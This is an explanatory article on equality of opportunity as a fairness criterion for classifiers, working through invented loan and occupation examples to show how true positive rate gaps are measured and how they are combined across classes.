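# Equality of opportunity for classifiers: measuring true positive rate gaps and combining them across classes

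## What does equality of opportunity ask of a classifier?

Equality of opportunity is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are programs that assign people or things to categories. Lenders, for example, use classifiers to predict who will repay a loan. The criterion requires a classifier to recognise the same share of the people who truly belong to the favourable category in each group. If 70% of the men who would repay a loan get one, then 70% of the women who would repay should get one too.

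Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named equality of opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, but the idea is about four decades older. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and in federally funded education, testing researchers began to look for a mathematical definition of a fair test. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, found several of today's criteria in that literature. Richard Darlington briefly introduced a form of what is now called demographic parity in 1971. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that the share of truly able candidates who pass should be the same in every group, which is equality of opportunity. Petersen and Novick considered equalised odds in 1976. The work then largely stopped, with no agreement on which definition was right. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still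 presents these three criteria as the standard notions of group fairness.

### The basic quantities

A classifier takes facts about a person, such as income and past debts, and assigns them a class, here "will repay" or "will default". Each person also has a true label, the class they actually belong to. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, used to divide people into groups and check for unequal treatment between them.

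Deleting the sensitive attribute from the inputs does not guarantee equality of opportunity, because other inputs usually predict that attribute. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of browsing history. A visit to one website may correlate only slightly with gender, but many such visits together can predict it quite accurately. So an auditor has to compare the classifier's decisions across groups.

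The discussion below uses an invented example from *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020), in which 100 people apply for loans, 60 from an orange group and 40 from a blue group.

| | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and the classifier predicts repayment (true positives) | 28 | 8 |
| Would repay, but the classifier predicts default (false negatives) | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, but the classifier predicts repayment (false positives) | 8 | 4 |
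| Would default, and the classifier predicts default (true negatives) | 12 | 16 |
| All applicants | 60 | 40 |

The lender accepts everyone for whom the classifier predicts repayment. Each rate is then one count divided by another.

| Quantity | Meaning here | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Of all applicants, the share who would repay | 40/60 = 0.67 | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Of those who would repay, the share accepted | 28/40 = 0.70 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
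| False positive rate (FPR) | Of those who would default, the share accepted | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Precision | Of those accepted, the share who would repay | 28/36 = 0.78 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Selection rate | Of all applicants, the share accepted | 36/60 = 0.60 | 12/40 = 0.30 |

(Anyone who checks these figures against the original should know that its running text attaches the two FPRs to the wrong groups. Its table of counts gives the values above.)

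TPR and precision are easy to confuse because both have the true positives in the numerator. TPR divides them by the number of applicants who would repay, which gives such an applicant's chance of getting the loan. Precision divides them by the number of loans made, which gives the lender the share that will be repaid. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, hides most of the gap in TPR. It is 0.67 for the orange group and 0.60 for the blue group, a gap of 7 percentage points, while the TPRs are 30 points apart. The accuracy gap is smaller because accuracy averages over repayers and defaulters, and the classifier is worse at identifying blue repayers but better at identifying blue defaulters.

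The table shows whether each applicant would repay a loan because Garg and colleagues stipulate it. A real lender never learns this about the people it turns away, so it cannot count its false negatives, which it needs to compute a TPR. It can still compute precision from the loans it made. In practice, TPRs therefore usually come from data that includes true labels for everyone, whatever the classifier predicted.

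### The definition, and the two choices inside it

Write $Y$ for the true label, with $Y=1$ for the favourable class (here, would repay), $\hat Y$ for the classifier's prediction, and $A$ for the sensitive attribute, with values 0 and 1 for the two groups. A classifier satisfies equality of opportunity, in the definition of Hardt and colleagues, if

$$\Pr\{\hat Y = 1 \mid A=0,\, Y=1\} \;=\; \Pr\{\hat Y = 1 \mid A=1,\, Y=1\}.$$

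The vertical bar means "among people for whom". Each side of the equation is one group's TPR, so the loan classifier fails this test, with a TPR of 0.70 for the orange group and 0.40 for the blue. It wrongly refuses twelve people in each group, but the blue group has fewer repayers, so it refuses twelve out of 20 there and twelve out of 40 in the orange group.

The definition conditions on the true label, so it compares repayers only with repayers. If an auditor instead compared selection rates, 0.60 and 0.30, the difference would depend both on how the classifier treats repayers and defaulters and on the share of repayers in each group. Conditioning on $Y=1$ removes the effect of that share. The justification is as much moral as statistical. Barocas and colleagues describe the true label as a way to divide the population into "strata of equal claim to acceptance". Two people who would both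 repay have the same claim to a loan, so a difference in how often they get one needs explaining, whereas a difference between a repayer and a defaulter does not. This argument assumes that the label is a good record of who deserves a loan, which is open to doubt.

The other choice is to look only at the favourable class. Hardt and colleagues have in mind outcomes such as college admission or promotion, where a false negative denies a qualified applicant an opportunity. A false positive, such as a loan to someone who defaults, gives the applicant something undeserved, and much of the cost falls on the lender. The definition therefore places no condition on how the classifier treats defaulters. Fairlearn is an open-source toolkit for measuring such disparities, and *Common fairness metrics*, in its documentation, similarly recommends the criterion where extra false positives are much less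 likely to do harm than missed true positives.

This makes it important to check which class is coded as positive. Many risk models code the bad outcome as 1, so the "positives" are people who default or commit a new crime. A standard routine for the TPR gap will then compare the groups' rates among these people instead of among those with the good outcome. In the loan example, coding default as 1 makes the "TPR" the share of defaulters whom the classifier catches, which is 12/20 = 0.60 for orange and 16/20 = 0.80 for blue. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 20, and blue now has the higher rate, even though its repayers are approved less often.

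The formula contains only $Y$, $\hat Y$ and $A$, so an outsider can check it using the eight counts in the first table, without seeing the model or its inputs. A useless classifier can also satisfy it. For example, a lender has equal TPRs in both groups if it accepts everybody (a TPR of 1) or refuses everybody (a TPR of 0). Equality of opportunity only compares groups, so a separate measure is needed to establish whether the classifier is any good.

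### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity drops the true label altogether and requires equal selection rates:

$$\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=0\}=\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=1\}.$$

Equalised odds requires the prediction $\hat Y$ to be independent of the protected attribute $A$ given the true label $Y$. With two classes, this means equal TPRs and equal FPRs across groups, so any classifier that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies equality of opportunity. The loan classifier violates all three criteria, since its selection rates are 0.60 and 0.30, its TPRs are 0.70 and 0.40, and its FPRs are 0.40 and 0.20.

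A perfect classifier would accept all the repayers and nobody else. Its TPR would be 1 and its FPR 0 in both groups, whatever their composition, because $\hat Y = Y$ leaves no errors. Equality of opportunity and equalised odds therefore always permit perfect prediction. Demographic parity permits it only when the groups have equal base rates, because a perfect classifier's selection rates are the base rates. Here they are 0.67 for orange and 0.50 for blue. To equalise the selection rates, the lender would have to turn away ten of the 40 orange repayers or lend to about seven blue applicants who will default. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity, since they find it hard to call a prediction discriminatory when it matches what actually happens. They also object that demographic parity permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the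 other, so long as the selection rates match.

Equality of opportunity is weaker than equalised odds, as a small change to the example shows. If the classifier accepts 14 of the 20 blue repayers instead of 8, and nothing else changes, both TPRs are 0.70 and equality of opportunity holds. Equalised odds still fails because the FPRs are 0.40 for orange applicants and 0.20 for blue, so an orange applicant who would default is twice as likely to get a loan as a blue one. Demographic parity fails too, with acceptance rates of 0.60 for orange applicants and 0.45 for blue. Precision is equal, at 28/36 and 14/18, both 0.78. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, TPRs and precision can both be equal even when base rates differ, but the FPRs must then differ, and the further apart the base rates are, the larger that difference may have to be.

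An identity in Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, ties the three criteria together. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the base rates of the two groups. Then

$$\text{selection gap} = \pi_0\,(\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{TPR}_1) + (1-\pi_0)(\mathrm{FPR}_0-\mathrm{FPR}_1) + (\pi_0-\pi_1)(\mathrm{TPR}_1-\mathrm{FPR}_1).$$

For the original loan table, with orange as group 0, the terms are 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, which add up to the observed 0.30. Most of the difference in selection rates comes from the unequal treatment of repayers, and rather little from the fact that the orange group has more of them. (The shares are not unique. Start from the blue group instead and the base-rate term rises from 0.03 to 0.05.)

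When equalised odds holds, the first two terms are zero, leaving only the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between TPR and FPR. Google's *Fairness*, part of its online course in machine learning, gives an admissions example. A college admits 14 of 35 qualified candidates from a majority group and 6 of 15 from a minority group, and no unqualified candidates from either, so the TPR is 40% and the FPR is 0 in both groups. But the majority group also has 45 unqualified candidates and the minority group only 5, so the overall admission rates are 17.5% and 30%. The base rates are 43.75% and 75%, and multiplying their difference by 0.4 gives the 12.5-point gap in admission rates.

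The identity also implies that equal selection rates do not guarantee equal TPRs. Rivas and Frank prove that a classifier with no selection gap can have any TPR gap from −1 to 1. In the extreme case, suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and the lender accepts exactly the repayers in one group and exactly the defaulters in the other. Both selection rates are one half, but the TPRs are 1 and 0.

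Rivas and Frank found something milder in their experiments. They trained two models to identify people earning more than $50,000 in Adult, a standard dataset of 45,222 records. They left sex out of the inputs and trained both models to withstand small deliberate distortions of the data. Without a fairness constraint, a logistic regression recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women by 17.3 points, and a small neural network did so by 8.7 points. Rivas and Frank then limited the difference between the average scores of men and women, a softened version of demographic parity. At an intermediate setting, this roughly halved the selection gap in both models and reversed the TPR gaps, to 3.0 and 8.7 points in favour of women. The 3.0-point gap is smaller than the spread between the three training runs behind it and means little alone, but as the limit tightened, the average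 gap changed sign in both models at every strength of distortion tested. At the intermediate setting, the network still selected men more often by about 10 points but recognised high-earning women more often than high-earning men, so an auditor who measured only one of these gaps and assumed the other had the same direction would be wrong.

A classifier can satisfy both equality of opportunity and demographic parity when base rates differ. In an example from Google's course, 6 of 18 qualified candidates are admitted in one group and 3 of 9 in the other, and the overall admission rate is 25% in both. The FPRs are close, at 10/46 (21.7%) and 6/27 (22.2%), but they cannot be equal. Barocas and colleagues prove that with two classes and different base rates, demographic parity and equalised odds exclude each other unless the prediction is independent of the true label. The last term of the identity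 has to be zero, which requires TPR to equal FPR if the base rates differ. Such a classifier accepts repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so it is no better than chance at telling repayers from defaulters.

### Writing the gap as a number

Classifiers rarely satisfy any of these equations exactly, so people report the distance from equality. The TPR gap of the original loan classifier is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. This is a signed difference, $\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{TPR}_1$, so a positive value means that group 0 has the higher rate. Rivas and Frank needed the sign to show the reversal they found. Readers can interpret the sign only if they know which group is group 0.

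The absolute difference, $|\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{TPR}_1|$, avoids that problem but doesn't show which group has the higher rate. It is also easier to extend beyond two groups. Fairlearn reports the highest group rate minus the lowest, so 0 means parity. For equalised odds, it computes the TPR and FPR differences and returns the larger. The loan classifier's gaps are 0.30 and 0.20, so its equalised odds difference is 0.30. That number alone doesn't show whether the larger gap is among repayers or defaulters.

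The third form is a ratio, usually the lowest rate divided by the highest, so 1 means parity. For the loan classifier it is 0.40/0.70 = 0.57. Ratios and differences can give very different impressions of the same classifier. Suppose one classifier has TPRs of 0.10 and 0.05, and another has TPRs of 0.90 and 0.85. Both have a difference of 0.05, or five more successes per hundred qualified people in one group than in the other, but their ratios are 0.50 and 0.94. Qualified members of the worse-off group are half as likely to succeed as those in the other group under the first classifier, and nearly as likely under the second.

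However, comparing classifiers by ratio gives different results depending on whether we count successes or failures. The second classifier misses 10% of the qualified people in one group and 15% in the other, so it wrongly refuses qualified people in the worse-off group 1.5 times as often. The first classifier's miss rates are 90% and 95%, which are almost equal in proportion. The first classifier is therefore more unequal by the ratio of successes, but the second is more unequal by the ratio of misses. The absolute difference is 0.05 either way. Neither measure is correct in itself, and an auditor who publishes the two groups' rates lets readers work out both.

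The choice between a difference and a ratio matters when someone sets a pass mark. Some fairness toolkits tell users to keep ratios between 80% and 125%, a practice that *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* traces to US law on disparate impact and criticises. Rates of 0.90 and 0.85 pass this test, while 0.10 and 0.05 fail it, although both pairs differ by 0.05. The lower bound comes from the "four-fifths rule" for selection rates in US federal employment law, where a violation is one piece of preliminary evidence of discrimination. Fairlearn's documentation states that the rule has no validity outside that setting.

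### The gap belongs to a cut-off as well as to a model

Most classifiers compute a score, and somebody picks a threshold above which the answer is yes. To see how the choice of threshold affects the gap, suppose that the loan classifier scores applicants from 0 to 100 and that the counts used so far came from a threshold of 60. The scores below are invented to fit those counts.

| Score | Orange, would repay | Blue, would repay | Orange, would default | Blue, would default |
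|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 12 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 to 79 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 40 to 59 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Below 40 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Now move the cut-off and leave the model, the applicants and their scores as they are.

| Cut-off | TPR, orange | TPR, blue | Difference | Ratio | FPR, orange | FPR, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
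| 40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A cautious lender with a cut-off of 80 satisfies equality of opportunity, and even equalised odds. A lender who uses the same model with a cut-off of 60 has a true positive rate (TPR) gap of 30 points, because many orange repayers but hardly any blue ones score in the sixties and seventies. At a cut-off of 40, most blue repayers are accepted and the gap falls to 10 points. The gap is zero if the lender accepts everybody or nobody, since all repayers are then treated alike. Calling a scoring model fair or unfair by this criterion therefore makes little sense without naming the cut-off. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), on software for human resources, lists sensitivity to the threshold among the key limitations of the TPR as a fairness measure.

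In real credit data too, a group's TPR depends on where its repayers' scores fall relative to the cut-off. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 credit scores from 2003, along with records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. A cut-off of 620, a common requirement for the best loan rates, gave unequal TPRs even though it was the same for everyone. Black borrowers who did not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian borrowers who did not default. TPRs can differ even when base rates are equal. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, simulates two groups that are equally likely to repay and differ only in the spread of their scores. With the most profitable common cut-off, repayers in one group still get fewer loans.

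The ROC curve shows all the cut-offs at once by plotting TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. Fairlearn's *Plotting ROC curves by sensitive feature* describes a function that draws one curve for each group. Each cut-off marks a point on each curve, and equality of opportunity holds at that cut-off when the points are at the same height. Two groups can have identical curves and still have different TPRs at the same cut-off, because a cut-off of 60 may fall high up on one curve and low down on the other. The score itself satisfies equalised odds only if every cut-off lands on the same point of both curves. Any common threshold then works, as Hardt and colleagues note, but such scores are rare. According to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), a single threshold for everyone typically cannot satisfy criteria of this kind, so a decision-maker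 who wants equal TPRs from an existing score usually has to give each group its own cut-off.

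## What does the criterion mean when there are more than two classes?

The loan classifier chooses between two classes, and every applicant prefers the same one. Many classifiers choose among more classes, such as occupations or diagnoses, and often no class is obviously preferable. To apply equality of opportunity to these classifiers, an auditor has to decide which classes count as opportunities. The auditor also has to decide whether it matters which wrong class the classifier predicts. This question doesn't arise with two classes, because there is only one wrong prediction for each true class.

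Suppose a recruitment site uses a classifier to sort the CVs of 500 women and 500 men into three occupations, and sends each person matching vacancies. A group-conditional confusion matrix shows how the classifier treats one group. Each row covers the people who truly belong to one class and shows what share of them the classifier puts in each class, so every row adds up to 1. These figures are invented, with the number of people in brackets.

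| Women, by true class | Predicted nurse | Predicted physician | Predicted surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse (300) | **0.90** | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Physician (100) | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.10 |
| Surgeon (100) | 0.25 | 0.05 | **0.70** |

| Men, by true class | Predicted nurse | Predicted physician | Predicted surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse (100) | **0.90** | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Physician (200) | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.10 |
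| Surgeon (200) | 0.05 | 0.25 | **0.70** |

(Some authors put the true classes in the columns, as Putzel (2022) does in a set of slides. The diagonal is the same either way.)

The diagonal, in bold, holds the TPRs. TPR parity for every class therefore means that the groups' matrices have equal diagonals. In symbols, for every class $k$ and every pair of groups $a$ and $b$,

$$\Pr\{\hat Y = k \mid Y=k,\, A=a\} \;=\; \Pr\{\hat Y = k \mid Y=k,\, A=b\}.$$

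The occupation classifier passes this test. It correctly labels 90% of nurses, 80% of physicians and 70% of surgeons in both groups, so all three TPR gaps are zero. But of the 30 female surgeons it mislabels, it labels 25 as nurses and 5 as physicians, while of the 60 male surgeons it mislabels, it labels 10 as nurses and 50 as physicians. A female surgeon is therefore five times as likely as a male surgeon to receive vacancies for nurses. The TPR gaps don't reflect this difference because they are calculated only from the diagonal of each group's confusion matrix.

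The TPR for a class doesn't measure which wrong classes the classifier predicts, which matters when some errors are more harmful than others. In an example from *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2025), a patient whose heart attack is mistaken for an anxiety attack may get no care, while one whose heart attack is mistaken for a stroke may get care late. Two groups could have the same TPR for heart attacks but very different chances of getting no care.

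The criterion constrains a smaller share of the confusion matrix as the number of classes grows. With $K$ classes, each row has $K-1$ free entries, because the row must sum to 1. Requiring equal diagonals across groups fixes one entry per row, which is 3 of the 6 free entries with three classes and 10 of the 90 with ten.

### Three definitions

*Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) gives three versions of the criterion, from strictest to loosest, as targets for an algorithm that corrects a trained classifier's predictions.

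| Definition | What has to be equal across groups | Occupation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Term-by-term equality of odds | Every cell of the matrix | Fails |
| Classwise equality of odds | The diagonal and the false detection rates | Fails |
| Multiclass equality of opportunity | The diagonal | Passes |

The first is equalised odds for any number of classes. Putzel and Lee recommend it for a tool that predicts how soon a person will commit another crime: within one year, two years, three years or never. Predicting three years is a much worse mistake when the truth is one year than when it is two, so they want each type of error to occur at the same rate in every group.

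For the middle definition, the classwise one, the paper's formula computes the share of a group's wrong predictions that falls in each class. The occupation classifier makes 80 mistakes about women, and 35 of them (44%) label someone a nurse. For men it is 30 of 110 (27%), so the definition fails. This definition is looser than the first because one error can offset another. Suppose each group has 100 people of each occupation and the TPRs stay the same. Among the women, the classifier labels 20 surgeons as nurses and 10 as physicians, 5 physicians as nurses and 15 as surgeons, and 10 nurses as physicians. Among the men, it labels 10 surgeons as nurses and 20 as physicians, 15 physicians as nurses and 5 as surgeons, and 10 nurses as surgeons. In each group, 25 people are wrongly labeled as nurses, 20 as physicians and 15 as surgeons. The classwise definition therefore holds, although women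 surgeons are twice as likely as men surgeons to be labeled as nurses.

However, term-by-term equality is guaranteed to imply the classwise version only when the groups have the same mix of true classes. If the site's classifier treated men exactly as it treats women, with the same matrix for both, 70 of its 110 mistakes about men (64%) would classify them as nurses, compared with 44% of its mistakes about women. The percentages would differ only because the men include more physicians and surgeons. Term-by-term equality would hold, but the classwise version, as the formula stands, would fail.

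Putzel and Lee illustrate the loosest definition with a college that assigns accepted students to an honours programme, a scholarship or regular admission. They argue that all three outcomes are good, so unequal errors may not be critical if the TPRs are equal. That seems too lenient even here. If students who belong in the honours programme but aren't placed there get scholarships in one group and regular admission in the other, the second group has grounds for complaint.

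Another impossibility result for two classes is that, if base rates differ between groups, a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds only if its predictions are uninformative. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that an informative classifier can satisfy both when there are three classes. Suppose 20% of each group are surgeons, 60% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and the rest are physicians. A classifier that recognises every surgeon and labels everyone else nurse or physician at random, with equal probability, has the same matrix for both groups. It also predicts 40% nurses, 40% physicians and 20% surgeons in each group. This works because the groups differ only in the mix of two classes that the classifier cannot tell apart. Grazioso and colleagues expect such a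 coincidence to be extremely rare in practice.

### Does the loosest version deserve the name?

In their taxonomy of fairness measures, Grazioso and colleagues mark equality of opportunity "not generalizable" beyond two classes and call the equal-diagonals condition "diagonal equality" instead. They argue that the two criteria differ because two-class equality of opportunity constrains only the predictions for people in the favourable class, while diagonal equality constrains one cell from every true class. The new name is also meant to reduce confusion, since earlier papers have called this condition or its complement "multi-class equal opportunity", "overall accuracy" and "overall misclassification rate". "Overall accuracy" is particularly misleading because groups with equal diagonals can still differ in accuracy. The occupation classifier has equal diagonals, but it classifies 84% of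 the women and 78% of the men correctly, because more of the men are surgeons, the class it recognises worst.

The strongest evidence for their view comes from the two-class case, where the diagonal holds the TPRs for "will repay" and "will default". The second is one minus the FPR, so equal diagonals mean equal TPRs and equal FPRs, which is equalised odds. The version of the loan classifier that accepts 70% of repayers in both groups, but 40% of orange defaulters and 20% of blue ones, satisfies equality of opportunity. An auditor who counts both classes, however, finds a gap of 0 for repayers and 20 points for defaulters. Software that takes the average or maximum gap across both classes of a binary task therefore measures a departure from equalised odds, even if the result is labelled equality of opportunity.

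There is still a good case for the old name. If we call any one class, say surgeon, favourable and all the others unfavourable, the definition of Hardt and colleagues requires exactly that the surgeon entries on the two diagonals be equal. The diagonal condition applies their definition to each class in turn, and the rationale still holds because the condition compares surgeons only with surgeons and nurses only with nurses. The condition fits whenever a correct label is good for the person who gets it. For example, a nurse wants to see vacancies for nurses, and a patient with any of three diseases wants the right diagnosis.

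The name "equality of opportunity" is a poor fit for equal TPRs in every class when some classes are penalties. If a lender sorts applicants into prime, subprime and reject, those who belong in the last tier gain nothing from being recognised. Requiring equal TPRs for "reject" means requiring equal strictness, which equality of opportunity deliberately leaves out. One can also keep a single favourable class and compare only its TPR. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, consider a similar shortcut for equalised odds, comparing how often each group receives one chosen label, and reject it because it gives that label a special status. Equality of opportunity, however, has always presupposed a preferred label. So "not generalizable" is too strong, because the criterion extends to more than two classes in at least two ways,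 though they are not equivalent. The term "TPR parity for every class" describes the diagonal condition without implying that it is the correct extension.

Grazioso and colleagues pair diagonal equality with off-diagonal equality, which requires every type of error to be equally common across groups. They prove that off-diagonal equality is equivalent to full equalised odds. Each row adds up to 1, so if all the errors in a row match across groups, the TPR must match too. Real classifiers never match exactly, so they keep off-diagonal equality as a way to measure departures. Small departures can add up. With five classes, if each of the four types of error in a row is 5 percentage points more common in one group, that group's TPR is 20 points lower.

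The names are also confusing in software. *Multi-Class Classification*, a documentation page for the company Holistic AI's open-source library of fairness measures, describes "Multiclass Equality of Opportunity" as the distance between the groups' whole confusion matrices. The library thus gives the quantity behind Putzel and Lee's strictest definition the name of their loosest. However, the formula printed beneath the description contains only TPRs. A separate function, documented in Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.multiclass_true_rates*, compares only the diagonals.

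The occupation classifier would pass under either function. The second returns 0 because the diagonals are identical. The first averages the absolute differences over all nine cells. Two cells differ by 0.20 and the other seven are equal, so the result is 0.04, and the documentation treats anything below 0.1 as fair. The second function also appears to count undefined TPRs as 0. In its worked example, some groups have no members in one of the classes, and the printed result of 0.667 comes out only if their TPRs for that class are set to 0. A group with no surgeons would then get the same surgeon TPR as a group whose surgeons the classifier always misses.

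### One class against the rest

Auditors who have only two-class measures often split a larger problem into several two-class problems, such as surgeon or not, physician or not, and nurse or not. This is called one-versus-rest reduction, and it can affect the results, as the occupation classifier shows.

| Test | TPR, women and men | FPR, women | FPR, men | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse against the rest | 0.90 | 35/200 = 0.18 | 30/400 = 0.08 | 0.10 |
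| Physician against the rest | 0.80 | 29/400 = 0.07 | 58/300 = 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Surgeon against the rest | 0.70 | 16/400 = 0.04 | 22/300 = 0.07 | 0.03 |

One-versus-rest tests can hide a difference in treatment and can also show one that does not exist. The largest difference between the two full matrices is 0.20, in which wrong labels surgeons get. None of the three tests shows a gap that large, because the FPRs for nurse and physician mix surgeons with people from another occupation, and the surgeon test does not distinguish between the two wrong labels. The last row shows unequal FPRs even though the classifier treats female and male nurses identically, and likewise female and male physicians. This 3-point gap arises only because physicians, who are labeled as surgeons more often than nurses are, make up a larger share of the men in "the rest" than of the women.

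Merging the classes other than surgeon after the classifier has made its predictions cannot change the TPR for surgeons, which is the share of them it classifies correctly. The TPR gap for any one class is therefore the same in the full confusion matrix and the reduced one.

Grazioso and colleagues measured the distortion on two datasets. They turned Adult, a dataset of census records, into a three-class task: low income with less education, low income with more education, and high income. The other dataset records whether students dropped out, graduated or were still enrolled. They trained random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees, and scored them in three ways. For the first score, they kept all three classes and took the largest difference between groups in any cell. For the second, they kept the same model and merged the classes afterwards. For the third,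 they merged the classes first and trained a new two-class model. They averaged each score over ten rounds of training and testing. The results for equalised odds between women and men were as follows.

| Class tested against the rest | All three classes kept | Merged after prediction | Merged before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: low income, less education | 0.334 | 0.091 | 0.070 |
| Adult: low income, more education | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.336 |
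| Adult: high income | 0.334 | 0.178 | 0.156 |
| Students: dropped out | 0.149 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| Students: enrolled | 0.149 | 0.090 | 0.092 |
| Students: graduated | 0.149 | 0.117 | 0.098 |

They conclude that reduction usually understates unfairness, by as much as 0.4, and that auditors should use measures that keep all the classes. Much of the shortfall, however, comes from how they set up the comparison. The full score is a maximum over all classes, while each reduced score looks at one class. On Adult, an auditor who ran all three tests and kept the largest result would get 0.334, the same as the full score, so the shortfall there comes from stopping after one class. The student data support their case better, since the largest merged score is 0.117 and the full score is 0.149. Part of this difference may still come from the averaging, because an average of ten maxima can exceed the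 largest of the three averages.

The most extreme figures come from splitting students by both gender and international status. The full score for equalised odds was 0.614, and it rose to 0.900 when the team added synthetic training examples to balance the groups. But international men were only 0.68% of the students. A maximum over many cells and four groups often comes from a very small group, where a few predictions can change a rate a lot.

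Reducing the classes to two can also overstate a gap. In the same four-way split, the full model's accuracy differed between groups by at most 0.243, but a model trained only to separate enrolled students from the rest had an accuracy gap of 0.404. Enrolled students were about 18% of the data, and the two-class model correctly identified only 42% of them but 92% of the others, so a group's accuracy depended heavily on the share of its members who were enrolled. The paper's explanation is convincing here, and the full model's score is an ordinary accuracy gap that isn't inflated by taking a maximum over classes.

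Grazioso and colleagues did not compare diagonal equality with two-class equality of opportunity, because they regard the two as different criteria. Their experiments therefore give little reason to avoid computing a TPR gap for each class, but they are evidence against reading anything more into a set of one-versus-rest tests. The choice also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias but does not specify which classes or measures to use. A two-class audit may therefore formally meet this requirement.

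### Counting the people whom a classifier treats differently

Whole confusion matrices are hard to compare at a glance, and the largest or average difference between their cells has no clear meaning. Sabato and colleagues propose Disparate Conditional Prediction (DCP), the share of the population that the classifier treats differently from the closest common baseline. A common baseline is a single confusion matrix that could apply to every group.

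For each group $a$ and true class $y$, they split the row of the group's matrix, written $\alpha_a^y$, into two parts:

$$\alpha_a^y = (1-\eta_a^y)\,b^y + \eta_a^y\, n_a^y.$$

The row $b^y$ is the baseline, the same for every group. The row $n_a^y$ is whatever special treatment group $a$ receives, and $\eta_a^y$ is the share of those people who receive it. DCP adds up these shares, weighted by the number of people concerned, and uses the baseline that makes the total smallest:

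$$\mathrm{DCP} = \min \sum_{a,\,y} \Pr\{A=a,\,Y=y\}\;\eta_a^y .$$

In the occupation example, the rows for nurses and physicians are the same in both groups, so only the surgeons contribute to the DCP. The best baseline covers 80% of the surgeons in each group. Among the women, it accounts for 80 people: 70 whom the classifier labels as surgeons, 5 as nurses and 5 as physicians. Among the men, it accounts for 160 people in the same proportions. That leaves 20 women, all labelled as nurses, and 40 men, all labelled as physicians. The DCP is therefore 60 out of 1,000 people, or 6%, even though the classifier's TPR gaps are all zero.

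If an auditor decides that either wrong label harms a surgeon equally, they can merge the two labels, and the DCP drops to zero. Sabato and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that treating some errors as equivalent never raises the DCP. Auditors can therefore use it to test the diagonal condition, full equality of the matrices, or anything in between, once they have decided which errors are equally bad.

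DCP can never exceed the error rate, because a perfect classifier is always available as the baseline, and the people treated differently from that baseline are those whom the classifier gets wrong. DCP can be calculated exactly and efficiently for two classes, but no efficient exact method is known for more, so Sabato and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound. They trained decision trees on US census data and compared people who work in different states. One three-class tree had an error rate of 11.7% and a DCP between 5.4% and 7.7%. For another, the error rate and DCP were both 1.85%, so no shared pattern of mistakes explained the errors better than a perfect baseline did. A tree that predicted the type of delivery for US births in 2017 was wrong in 30.8% of cases, but its DCP by the mother's race was at most 1.1%, which means it predicted nearly equally badly for all racial groups.

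The bounds are sometimes too far apart to be useful. For an eight-class tree, the share of the population that the classifier treats differently could be anywhere from 8.3% to 23.6%.

The method can also give a best case when people outside the company can't see the confusion matrices. It needs only the size of each group, how often the classifier predicts each class there and how common each class really is. It then searches for the set of matrices that fits those totals and has the lowest DCP. With more than two classes, the search may miss the true minimum, so its result must be accompanied by a lower bound. In the births data, grouped by who attended the delivery, the search gave a DCP of 0.75%, while the actual matrices gave between 1.9% and 2.1%. An outside auditor would have learned that some unfairness was likely but would have underestimated it by more than half.

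DCP weights each row by the share of the population in it, so small classes barely affect it. The 2022 paper says that a rare disease wrongly diagnosed twice as often in one group would produce a high value, which is hard to reconcile with this weighting. Suppose surgeons are 1% of the population, half of them women, and a classifier recognises every male surgeon and no female ones. If it treats men and women alike in every other class, its DCP is 0.5%, while the TPR gap for surgeons is 100 percentage points.

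## How are the gaps combined into a single score?

A classifier that sorts people into 28 occupations has 28 TPRs for each group, so an audit of four groups produces 112 numbers. The usual parity scores condense only the diagonals of the groups' confusion matrices into one figure, whereas Disparate Conditional Prediction condenses the whole matrices. In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) reviewed how language processing researchers calculate parity scores. They list nine formulas for combining groups and three for combining classes, which already allow 27 different scores.

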